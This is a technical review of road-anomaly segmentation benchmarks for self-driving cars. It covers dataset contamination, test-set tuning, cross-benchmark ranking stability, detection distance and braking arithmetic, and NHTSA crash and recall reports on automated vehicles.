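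Stand-ins and pretraining images may contain the kinds of objects that the test treats as unknown. Seven of the 19 species in CamVid OOD, including bear, cow and zebra, are labelled classes in COCO. If the animals are spread evenly over the species, these seven appear in about 86 of the 233 test images. If a detector trained on pasted COCO bears flags a pasted bear in the test, it has recognised something it was taught to flag. It could also flag the bear by recognising signs of pasting.

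BDD-Anomaly has a less obvious problem. Liu and colleagues removed every COCO image that contained a Cityscapes class, which left 46,751 images. This also removed motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which are Cityscapes classes. But a researcher who filtered only against BDD-Anomaly's known classes would keep all three, and the detector would then train on hundreds of motorcycles marked as anomalies.

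StreetHazards is harder to contaminate directly because its hazards are rendered models. But a detector could still learn about bathtubs from everyday photographs and apply that to the rendered ones.

The choice of stand-ins affects the results. *Mask2Anomaly* compares detectors trained on two random sets of 300 COCO images. On one set of road obstacles, DenseHybrid's AUPR was 66.9% with the first and 79.6% with the second. The paper's own detector varied less, by at most about five points on the four test sets. The comparison does not show whether overlap with the test objects caused the variation, since the two COCO sets could also differ in the size or variety of their objects.

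A researcher could check this directly with fairly little effort by training the same detector twice, once with all of COCO's animals among the stand-ins and once without the seven species, and comparing how many of those 86 animals each version finds. The sample is small, so only a large difference would be convincing. Using the same number of stand-ins both times would rule out the possibility that one version did better just because it trained on more of them.

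Removing the overlap from a large pretrained model's training data is harder. One person can look through 300 stand-in photographs in an afternoon, but nobody can inspect a web-scale collection by hand, and its owner may not publish it. Automated searches would find many of the bears but miss others. Synthetic stand-ins do not necessarily solve the problem either. Rai, Mancini and colleagues generate theirs with a model trained on Pascal and COCO photographs, and they mark the large version in their results table as also using real outside objects.

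A carmaker has no reason to follow these rules. If a model has seen a million photographs of bears, a car should use that knowledge, because keeping the detector ignorant does nothing for pedestrians or passengers. But detecting bears after that training doesn't show that the detector can find *unknown* objects, since a car that has learned about bears may be no better prepared for something nobody has photographed.

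The two sides need different tests. Those who worry about overlap need one that shows how a detector handles an object absent from all its training data. For a pretrained model, the most practical approach may be to invent the objects. A simulator can render shapes that exist nowhere else, vary their surfaces and sizes independently, and place them on the road. StreetHazards also inserts objects by simulation, but they are unsuitable for this test because they include things like kangaroos and submarines, which are common on the web.

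Those who defend outside knowledge should test the complete system on obstacles that vehicles actually meet, weighted by how common and dangerous they are, and allow any training data. A carmaker could learn from a good result how much of the existing problem the detector covers, but would learn less about how it would handle next year's new delivery robot. A carmaker would want this test before the one on invented objects, but a detector that passed only this test would need retraining each time something new appeared on the road.

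## How do other road-anomaly benchmarks differ, and are these three still used?

Researchers now test many new detectors on other datasets. The best known are Lost and Found (2016), Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan et al., 2021). These suit networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street images, whereas CamVid OOD, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly each include their own training images.

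### Six benchmarks side by side

Fishyscapes has several parts, and the table covers the one with real objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two sets of images, one for each of its tasks.

| Dataset | Source of anomalies | Types | Test images | Anomalies' share of scored pixels | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | animals pasted into photographs | 19 species | 233 | – | no |
| StreetHazards | 3D models rendered in a simulator | 250 models | 1,500 | – | no |
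| BDD-Anomaly, three classes | classes held out of training | 3 | 810 | 1.0% | no |
| Lost and Found | real objects on German roads | 9 | 1,203 | 0.8% | no |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | some of the same photographs, relabelled | 7 | 373 | 0.3% | in part |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | photographs from the web | 26 | 100 | 14.4% | yes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | real objects placed on roads | 31 | 327 | 0.3% | yes |

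The pixel shares are calculated from Chan and colleagues' counts, which do not cover CamVid OOD or StreetHazards. The 373 images listed for Fishyscapes probably include the hidden images, since Chan and colleagues say the public part has 100.

The number of types depends on how finely people sort the objects. Genilotti and colleagues give 42 for Lost and Found, probably because they count individual objects, while Chan and colleagues count categories. More images don't always mean more variety. Lost and Found's 1,203 images are closely spaced video frames from only 13 scenes, and some are nearly identical. SegmentMeIfYouCan's 100 anomaly images each show a different scene.

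Lost and Found uses the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, so its streets resemble those in a Cityscapes network's training images. It labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for both. Chan and colleagues therefore removed the images with those anomaly labels, along with some that had faulty labels, which left 1,043 images.

Sources disagree about how much of each Lost and Found image is labelled. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), a paper on speeding up a detector, chose the dataset on the grounds that every object in the frame is labelled. Chan and colleagues found labels only for the road and the obstacles, about 15% of the pixels. If they are right, scoring the whole frame requires treating the unlabelled pixels as ordinary.

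Fishyscapes also has two parts with pasted objects, described in *A new benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation in driving scenes* (Pani, 2025). One pastes objects from PASCAL VOC into Cityscapes photographs. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, this part has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones. The other uses objects from the web, found with a changing list of search terms. Its creators planned to update the objects every few months so that tuning a detector to earlier ones would help little.

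### Why hidden labels and a leaderboard matter

Public labels let researchers tune a detector on the test data, as Besnier and colleagues did when they chose ObsNet's training disturbance by its score on CamVid OOD. This can inflate scores substantially even when nobody means to cheat. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a detector, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If the team publishes the best score, it will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

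SegmentMeIfYouCan makes this harder by releasing its test images without their labels. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) notes that researchers can get test scores only by submitting to the public leaderboard. The benchmark supplies 10 labelled anomaly images and 30 labelled obstacle images for checking that a program runs correctly, but Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they show so few kinds of scene and object.

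The protection is incomplete, because a team can submit many times and keep its best result. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may still fit their methods to the benchmark. The 100 anomaly test images also extend an older public set of 60 photographs called RoadAnomaly. Only 68 of the test images were new, so about a third apparently come from the older set. Anyone who uses RoadAnomaly to choose a detector's settings is therefore tuning partly on the test images. *SAFe*, for instance, compares design choices by their average score on RoadAnomaly and two parts of Fishyscapes.

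A leaderboard also scores every detector with the same program, which prevents mismatches like the 6.6% and 94.7% reported for softmax confidence on StreetHazards. But entrants still choose their own segmentation network and training data.

### Any unfamiliar object, or any obstacle

SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly task asks a detector to find everything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image. Its obstacle task asks for everything on the road that a car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Only the road and the objects on it count in the obstacle task. The rest of the image is void. Here is how the two sets of rules treat some invented cases:

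| What the image shows | Anomaly task | Obstacle task |
|---|---|---|
| Bear on the road | should be flagged | should be flagged |
| Bear in a field beside the road | should be flagged | void |
| Child on the road | ordinary | should be flagged |
| Fallen tree on the road | ordinary | should be flagged |
| Crack in the asphalt | ordinary | ordinary |

The obstacle task is closer to what a driver needs. A driver has to stop for a child or a tree in the road as well as a bear, but can usually carry on past a bear in a field. The task also avoids the arguments that affect StreetHazards about whether a fire truck is an unfamiliar object or just a vehicle, because anything blocking the lane counts as an obstacle.

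The obstacle images test less than the task's definition covers. Chan and colleagues chose objects that are also unfamiliar, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so that detectors built for the anomaly task could compete. They removed the children and bicycles from Lost and Found for the same reason. A detector that ignored every child on the road could therefore get a perfect score on both collections. That may be acceptable if another part of the car's software detects children, but the benchmark does not test this.

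Scoring only the road also hides false alarms elsewhere. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* argues that a detector may flag things outside the scored area, which would cause false warnings when it processed whole images in a vehicle. A car could discard detections off the road, but it would first have to locate the road exactly.

Methods can rank differently on the two tasks. Dropout roughly matched softmax confidence on the anomaly images but did far worse on the obstacle images, with an AUPR of 3.7% against 15.7%. Chan and colleagues used a weaker segmentation network for dropout, which may explain part of the gap.

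### What newer datasets add

CARLA-WildLife (2022) consists of simulated video in which the unfamiliar objects include animals. Video lets researchers check whether a detector keeps flagging the same animal as the car approaches or loses it every few frames.

OoDIS (2024) adds separate outlines for each object in SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which makes the test much harder. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images, *SAFe* has an average precision of 95.9% when scored pixel by pixel, but only 17.7% when it has to outline each object separately. On the obstacle images, the figures are 95.5% and 41.7%. The newer PANIC dataset also sorts the unfamiliar objects into categories, so researchers can test whether a system groups two unknown objects of the same kind together.

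*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* uses lidar scans instead of photographs, so a detector has to flag points in three-dimensional space. Anomalous points are very rare in this data. *ReinSeg* (2026), a detector that combines lidar with eight cameras, was evaluated on 1,960 scans with about 194 million points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. On average, about 45 of the nearly 99,000 points in each scan are anomalous. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary points would raise about 990 false alarms per scan, or about 22 for every anomalous point.

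ClimaOoD (December 2025) uses generated images to combine unfamiliar objects with different kinds of weather, so researchers can in principle show the same kind of object in sunshine and in fog. BDD-Anomaly also includes rain and snow, but its creators could not choose which objects appeared in those scenes.

Every image in SegmentMeIfYouCan contains an anomaly, so the benchmark also lacks examples of ordinary driving. Genilotti and colleagues list this among their reasons for choosing AnoVox, a dataset made in the CARLA simulator, where only about 15% of camera frames contain an anomaly. They used 1,850 of its frames to test whether a detector could tell that a scene contained anything unusual, as well as where it was. PatchCore, a detector from industrial inspection, almost always ranked images with anomalies above ordinary ones (an AUROC of 99%), but its average precision for pixels never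 exceeded 9%, so it could have warned a driver that something was wrong but not shown where.

### A new CARLA benchmark from Turin

Andrea Pani's 2025 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino uses CARLA, the simulator that produced StreetHazards. Pani gives three reasons for making a new dataset. In most existing datasets, the only anomalies are new kinds of object, and Pani wanted to include familiar things in strange situations, such as a fallen tree or a badly parked car. Most also contain only camera images, whereas CARLA can simulate lidar as well. Finally, Pani wanted a continuous recording, like a real car's, so that detectors could use changes over time.

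The dataset has 33 kinds of object, including mattresses, ladders, guitars and hay bales. In each of 25 simulated drives, the program places up to three objects on the car's planned route, and the car keeps driving until it hits them. This fixes the main fault of StreetHazards, whose hazards are mostly in places where no car would drive. Three cameras recorded a total of 3,819 images.

The dataset also has weaknesses. Pani removed all other vehicles from the test drives because they kept hitting the objects first, so an empty road hints that there is an object ahead. The training and test images come from the same eight towns, whereas StreetHazards uses different towns for each. Each kind of object also has only one model with one surface, which Pani names as the main difficulty in building such datasets.

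Pani trained three detectors on ordinary images from the simulator. Mask2Anomaly, which was also trained on pasted COCO objects, had an AUPR of 64.0%, but its FPR95 was 95.0%, meaning that to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels it would also have to flag 95% of the normal ones. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists an FPR95 of 14.6% for the same method on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images and 0.2% on its obstacle images.

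The failure varied with the time of day. FPR95 was 9.1% at sunset and 9.8% at night but 97.2% at noon, and Pani could not explain why. Pani also split the images by weather into rain, clear, and cloudy or wet, and FPR95 was below 22% in each group. But these groups contain only 2,580 of the 3,819 images, so the worst failures are probably among the other 1,239, which would be a good place to start looking for an explanation.

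### Does a good detector stay good on another benchmark?

Three detectors with StreetHazards scores in earlier papers also appear in He and colleagues' results for SegmentMeIfYouCan. The table gives each detector's AUPR in per cent.

| Detector | StreetHazards | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7.5 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 78.0 | 87.1 |
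| Mask2Anomaly | 58.1 | 88.7 | 93.3 |

The detectors rank in the same order in every column. DenseHybrid has a lower FPR95 than Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly images (9.8% against 14.6%), a small oddity that also appeared on StreetHazards. StreetHazards therefore seems to distinguish weak detectors from strong ones, despite unrealistic scenes such as floating bathtubs.

RbA is a counterexample. It did poorly on StreetHazards, but *SAFe* lists it at 94.5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images and 95.1% on its obstacle images, ahead of Mask2Anomaly on both. A team that relied on StreetHazards alone might have rejected one of the best detectors on the newer benchmark.

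Rankings also change between benchmarks that use only real photographs. Chan and colleagues ran 11 detectors on their obstacle images and on the cleaned version of Lost and Found. The rank correlation between the two sets of AUPR results is 0.67, where 1 means the detectors are in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. It rises to 0.90 without one method, which estimates how typical a pixel's features are of Cityscapes. That method came fourth on Lost and Found, with an AUPR of 61.7%, and last on the new obstacle images, with 0.8%. Lost and Found's roads resemble those in Cityscapes, but the newer images include gravel and cracked asphalt, which the method probably mistook for obstacles.

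Benchmark rankings agree less closely on the anomaly task. Across ten detectors, the rank correlation between Fishyscapes Lost and Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan is only 0.44. One method, which redraws the street from its labels and looks for differences, came ninth on the first and third on the second.

Recent detectors show the same instability, and a lead of a few points on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict which detector will do better on another. *SAFe* compares several on SegmentMeIfYouCan and on ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025. PixOOD, which relies on a large pretrained model, scores 88.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles, behind the detectors UNO (93.2%) and EAM (92.9%). On one of ISSU's obstacle sets, with all three trained on Cityscapes, PixOOD scores 84.3%, compared with 49.1% for UNO and 43.0% for EAM.

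### Who still uses the three datasets?

Recent detector papers largely use other benchmarks. In 2026, He and colleagues, Yan and Elger, and *LARAD* reported results on RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. *SAFe* used SegmentMeIfYouCan, OoDIS, ISSU and PANIC. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) used SegmentMeIfYouCan. None of these papers tested on StreetHazards, BDD-Anomaly or CamVid OOD. They are only a sample, and other researchers may still report results on the older datasets.

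Reviews and software also use other datasets. Shoeb and colleagues compare methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles and the cleaned version of Lost and Found. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* analyses five sets of photographs and one set of lidar scans, none from CamVid, StreetHazards or BDD100K. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for measuring how uncertain a network is, runs its segmentation benchmark on MUAD, which has 1,668 out-of-distribution test images.

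BDD-Anomaly is still used in a modified form. *Prior2Former*, from 2025, borrows its idea of holding out BDD100K classes for a broader task, in which the network has to separate individual unknown objects as well as label the rest of the scene. It holds out motorcycles and bicycles but not trains, which matches neither version of BDD-Anomaly. It also scores only objects larger than 2,500 pixels (about 50 by 50), which excludes many distant bicycles. Its results are therefore not comparable with the older ones.

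BDD100K itself is still regularly used for tests with bounding boxes, including those by Montoya and colleagues in 2025 and Lee and colleagues in 2026. A claim that "BDD100K" remains a current benchmark for unfamiliar objects is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the test.

Convenience is probably the main reason for the shift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* calls Cityscapes the de facto standard training set for driving segmentation. A team with a Cityscapes network can run it on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan straight away, but needs to train another network for each of the three older datasets. BDD-Anomaly is also less appealing because it overlaps with the Cityscapes classes and contains labelling mistakes.

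StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly still have two advantages over SegmentMeIfYouCan. They provide their own training images and test labels for the known classes. ISSU also provides both and looks like the closest replacement.

SegmentMeIfYouCan may soon need replacing too. In 2021, the best detector scored about 85% on both of its tasks. Of the ten detectors *SAFe* lists, nine score above 90% on the anomaly images and eight score above 90% on the obstacles. With only 100 anomaly images, a half-point difference between two detectors could come from a single photograph.

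## What does a good score say about a car on the road?

CamVid OOD, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly mainly test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar object's pixels, which is only the first step towards avoiding the object. On the road, the detector has to flag the object while the car still has room to stop. The driving software then has to determine whether the object is in the way, confirm the detection in later frames or with another sensor, and brake or steer. It also has to avoid stopping for false alarms such as shadows.

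| Step | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the object's pixels | tested | tested | tested |
| Flag them early enough | no distances | no distances | no distances |
| Judge whether the object is in the way | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Confirm it in later frames | impossible | possible, but the camera moves unevenly | only with the original videos |
| Confirm it with another sensor | camera only | camera only | camera only |
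| Brake or steer without false stops | not tested | not tested | not tested |

### Half a metre at 50 metres

Suppose a box half a metre wide and half a metre tall lies on the road 50 metres ahead. The camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees. Without lens distortion, the width of the box in the image is:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

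The focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view, or 640 / tan 45° = 640 pixels. The box is therefore 640 × 0.5 / 50 = 6.4 pixels wide and covers about 41 of the image's 921,600 pixels. With a 60-degree field of view, it would cover about 123 pixels. Many segmentation networks compute their features on a grid at least eight times coarser than the image, so at 90 degrees the whole box could fit inside one cell.

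An average anomaly patch in BDD-Anomaly covers 0.55% of the image, or about 5,070 pixels at this size. The box would have to be about 4.5 metres from the camera to look that large. A detector could miss every such box at 50 metres with almost no effect on its pixel scores.

A car keeps moving while its detector processes an image. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, measured 0.18 seconds per image for the RbA detector and 0.37 seconds for the largest version of their own. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 0.18 seconds and 5.1 metres in 0.37 seconds.

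If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 m/s², the car travels another 5.6 metres before it starts to slow and 16.1 metres more before it stops. With the slower detector, the total stopping distance is about 27 metres. A detector that flags the box at 50 metres leaves plenty of room to stop, but if it first flags the box at 20 metres, the car hits the box at about 32 km/h. At 100 km/h the total rises to 86 metres, and at that distance the box covers only about 14 pixels.

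### Waiting for a second look

At 0.37 seconds per image, a detector processes about 9,700 images an hour. If one image in a thousand contained a false alarm large enough to trigger the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily about ten times an hour. Software can reduce this by waiting until an object appears in three images in a row. The same shadow or patch of wet asphalt usually stays in view, so three false alarms in a row would be much more common than the once in a billion tries expected if errors were independent. Waiting for two more images also means that a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres further before it brakes.

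Waiting works only if the detector keeps detecting real objects, and a good pixel score doesn't guarantee that. Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*, tested a detector on 26 simulated videos from CARLA-WildLife. The detector had an AUPR of 79.5% and an FPR95 of 1.4%. Yet the tracking program that linked its detections from frame to frame followed the objects in about 54% of the frames where they were visible. It followed eight of the 62 objects in fewer than a fifth of those frames.

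Maag and colleagues also filmed 20 real sequences in which the camera approaches objects such as bags, balls and scooters. They recorded the distance to each object, and the flagged area generally matched the object better as the camera came closer. But the sequences start 20 metres from the object, and by the braking figures above, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs almost 22 metres to stop even if detection is instant. The videos can therefore show whether a detector keeps detecting an object as the camera approaches, but not whether it would have found the object in time to stop from that speed.

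A second sensor can confirm an object without waiting for more images. Lidar can detect an object half a metre tall in the lane even if no network can classify it. A car with lidar might therefore avoid a box that its camera software missed, and a camera-only score would understate how safe that car is.

### Is the object in the way?

Zheng and colleagues' detector tries to ignore anomalies that don't matter for driving. It starts with the anomaly scores of an existing detector, usually RbA, and with the area that the segmentation network has labelled road. It then multiplies the two:

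filtered score = anomaly score × road mask

The mask is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it gives a strange statue in a garden a filtered score of zero. But an unfamiliar object on the road may not be labelled road either. If the network calls a sofa in the lane a car, the sofa leaves a hole in the mask, and the multiplication sets its score to zero even though the detector should report it. To fill small holes, Zheng and colleagues shrink the road area and then grow it again. In the standard definitions of these operations, that order removes small specks of road, and the reverse order fills holes. A later stage of their detector also protects against lost objects by combining the filtered scores with the original ones. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines objects, then draws the final mask.

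They tested the parts separately on two sets of real photographs. The figures are percentages.

| Version | RoadAnomaly AUPR | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA alone | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| RbA and SAM | 92.3 | 4.7 | 73.0 | 5.6 |
| RbA, SAM and road filter | 92.4 | 4.3 | 74.9 | 4.9 |
| Full detector, which also adds anomaly scores to SAM's image features | 92.5 | 4.0 | 76.1 | 3.5 |

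On RoadAnomaly, SAM's outlines account for nearly all the gain in AUPR. The road filter helps more on Fishyscapes, where it adds 1.9 of the 5.3 points gained. Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector on CamVid OOD, StreetHazards or BDD-Anomaly.

Whether an object is on the road is also only a rough guide to whether it matters. A deer on the verge may be in the lane two seconds later. A mattress on the far side of a divided highway is on a road but not in the car's way. Judging whether an object matters requires the car's planned path and the object's likely movement, which a single image doesn't contain. Even a correct path estimate doesn't help if the planner doesn't use it, as happened in the Tempe crash with objects that Uber's software labelled "other".

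### Measuring the braking instead of the pixels

Some recent studies score what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) introduces a method that probes the planner with hypothetical objects to decide where the detector should look. The researchers ran it three times on each of 155 simulated routes. A separate program steered the car, so that only the braking varied. They counted how often the car failed to brake when it needed to, how often it braked hard unnecessarily, and how many collisions it could have prevented. At 50 km/h, a collision counted as preventable only if the need to brake arose at least 2.7 seconds before contact.

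The new method had the fewest missed braking episodes and the fewest needless hard stops. However, braking could not have prevented most collisions on the routes, and the researchers describe the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

A test should count both kinds of error because a change can reduce one and increase the other. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes extra training for models that turn camera images directly into driving actions. On recorded scenes in which a pedestrian emerges, the training raised one model's collision-free rate from 55.9% to 74.0%, but its rate of needless braking in matched control scenes rose to 12.8%. Another model braked needlessly in every control scene, even after training. A test with only emerging pedestrians would have made that model look better than it was,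 and a set of test images that all contain anomalies has the same flaw.

Driving outcomes don't give a single ranking of methods either. *WZPlanner* (2026) compares four methods on simulated routes through work zones, in clear weather, fog and storms. One method had the highest driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties, but another completed the most routes successfully. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) also measures collisions and lane departures, in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings.

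None of these four studies tests anomaly segmentation, so they don't show how much a better AUPR improves driving. To find out, a researcher could put several detectors with known StreetHazards scores into the same simulated car, place objects in its lane, and check whether the detectors with better scores cause fewer collisions and false stops.

### What automated cars have actually hit

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 of them from July 2021 to June 2025. Among light vehicles, about 10% of the crashes were frontal impacts with something other than moving traffic. In 106 of those, the car had no safety driver:

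| What the driverless car hit | Share of the 106 crashes |
|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 17% |
| Speed bumps and other impacts to the underside | 13% |
| Chains, cables and ropes | 12% |
| Automatic gate arms | 10% |
| Animals | 9% |

Anomaly benchmarks are meant to cover objects such as debris and animals. Chains, gate arms and speed bumps are ordinary objects, though none of them has its own class in StreetHazards. Even a familiar chain can be hard to see because it is thin. At 20 metres, a chain two centimetres thick is less than one pixel thick in the example camera's image. Espeland gives descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims, and the statistics do not show whether the cars' software had been trained on these objects.

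Recall reports, which manufacturers file with NHTSA, give more detail about individual faults. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software in 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, so it doesn't establish whether perception was at fault.

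Other Waymo recalls suggest failures after detection. A car that hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in 2024 had evidently detected something there. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the conditions for such a collision included a "low damage score" from the perception system and a map with no hard road edge by the pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected flood water it could not safely cross on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down, but kept going. A perfect anomaly score would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the danger.

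Errors around closed freeway lanes have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 Waymo cars that entered work zones in April and May 2026, some by driving between the cones. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June, but eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three others did so on November 9, days after another update. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over this problem and, separately, over failures to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, no one was hurt in the 11 autumn incidents, and Waymo has withdrawn its cars from freeways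 for now.

Cones, closure signs and police officers are all familiar, but the software misjudged what they meant in a particular arrangement. The same is true of school buses. In the cases described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* lists eleven categories of things that drivers need to notice, which are useful for sorting these cases. Only one category is for new kinds of object. The paper puts construction under unusual events and a police officer's gesture under ordinary things that affect the current manoeuvre.

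Avride, like Waymo, has had such problems. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of its cars, all with a safety operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. It suggests excessive assertiveness and insufficient driving competence as possible causes, and does not mention unfamiliar objects.

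None of these recalls or investigations therefore established unfamiliarity as the cause, though it could have contributed to the collisions with chains and gates. This doesn't show that the problem is minor, because regulators usually open a case when a fault recurs, and a single collision with a fallen piano might never lead to a recall. The crash statistics are better evidence that strange objects matter, since debris is the largest of the five groups listed.

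### What the safety standards ask

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to unknown hazards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. It also has to search for unknown ones, for example through long test drives and varied simulations, until it can argue that few remain. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the machine-learned parts of a car. Developers who follow it derive requirements for those parts from the safety of the whole vehicle, justify their choice of training and test data, and monitor the system in use.

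Neither document sets a pass mark, such as an AUPR of 90%. A manufacturer can include a benchmark score in its safety argument, but the score supports only a narrow claim about how well one component separates certain pixels. Using a public dataset as evidence about the unknown is also a logical problem, because engineers know about all 250 hazards once researchers have published them.

Even a detector with a perfect score could still miss objects on the road. If a detector finds all 250 hazards in StreetHazards, the usual 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3 / 250, or 1.2%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 unfamiliar objects a day could miss 12 of them. The limit also assumes that the hazards are a random sample of what cars meet, which they are not.

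### A useful minimum, or a misleading one?

These tests are useful because they are cheap, repeatable and safe. A detector that misses large rendered objects in plain view is unlikely to find a 41-pixel box, so an engineer can reject it before anyone builds a test track. Engineers can also use the same images to check whether a software update has made detection worse, which is valuable for a fleet whose software changes every few weeks.

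The argument against these benchmarks is that good detectors can score poorly on them and the wrong improvements can raise scores. RbA does well on SegmentMeIfYouCan but poorly on StreetHazards, which makes it doubtful that the benchmarks can serve even as a minimum standard. A team that tunes its detector for StreetHazards gets no extra credit for finding hazards in the car's lane and no penalty if the detector reacts too late.

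Requiring a minimum score makes sense if engineers investigate a bad score and move on to testing the rest of the driving system only after a good one. The argument for a minimum fails if a company presents the score as a safety figure, because the three datasets provide no way to convert an AUPR into the share of objects that a car would avoid.
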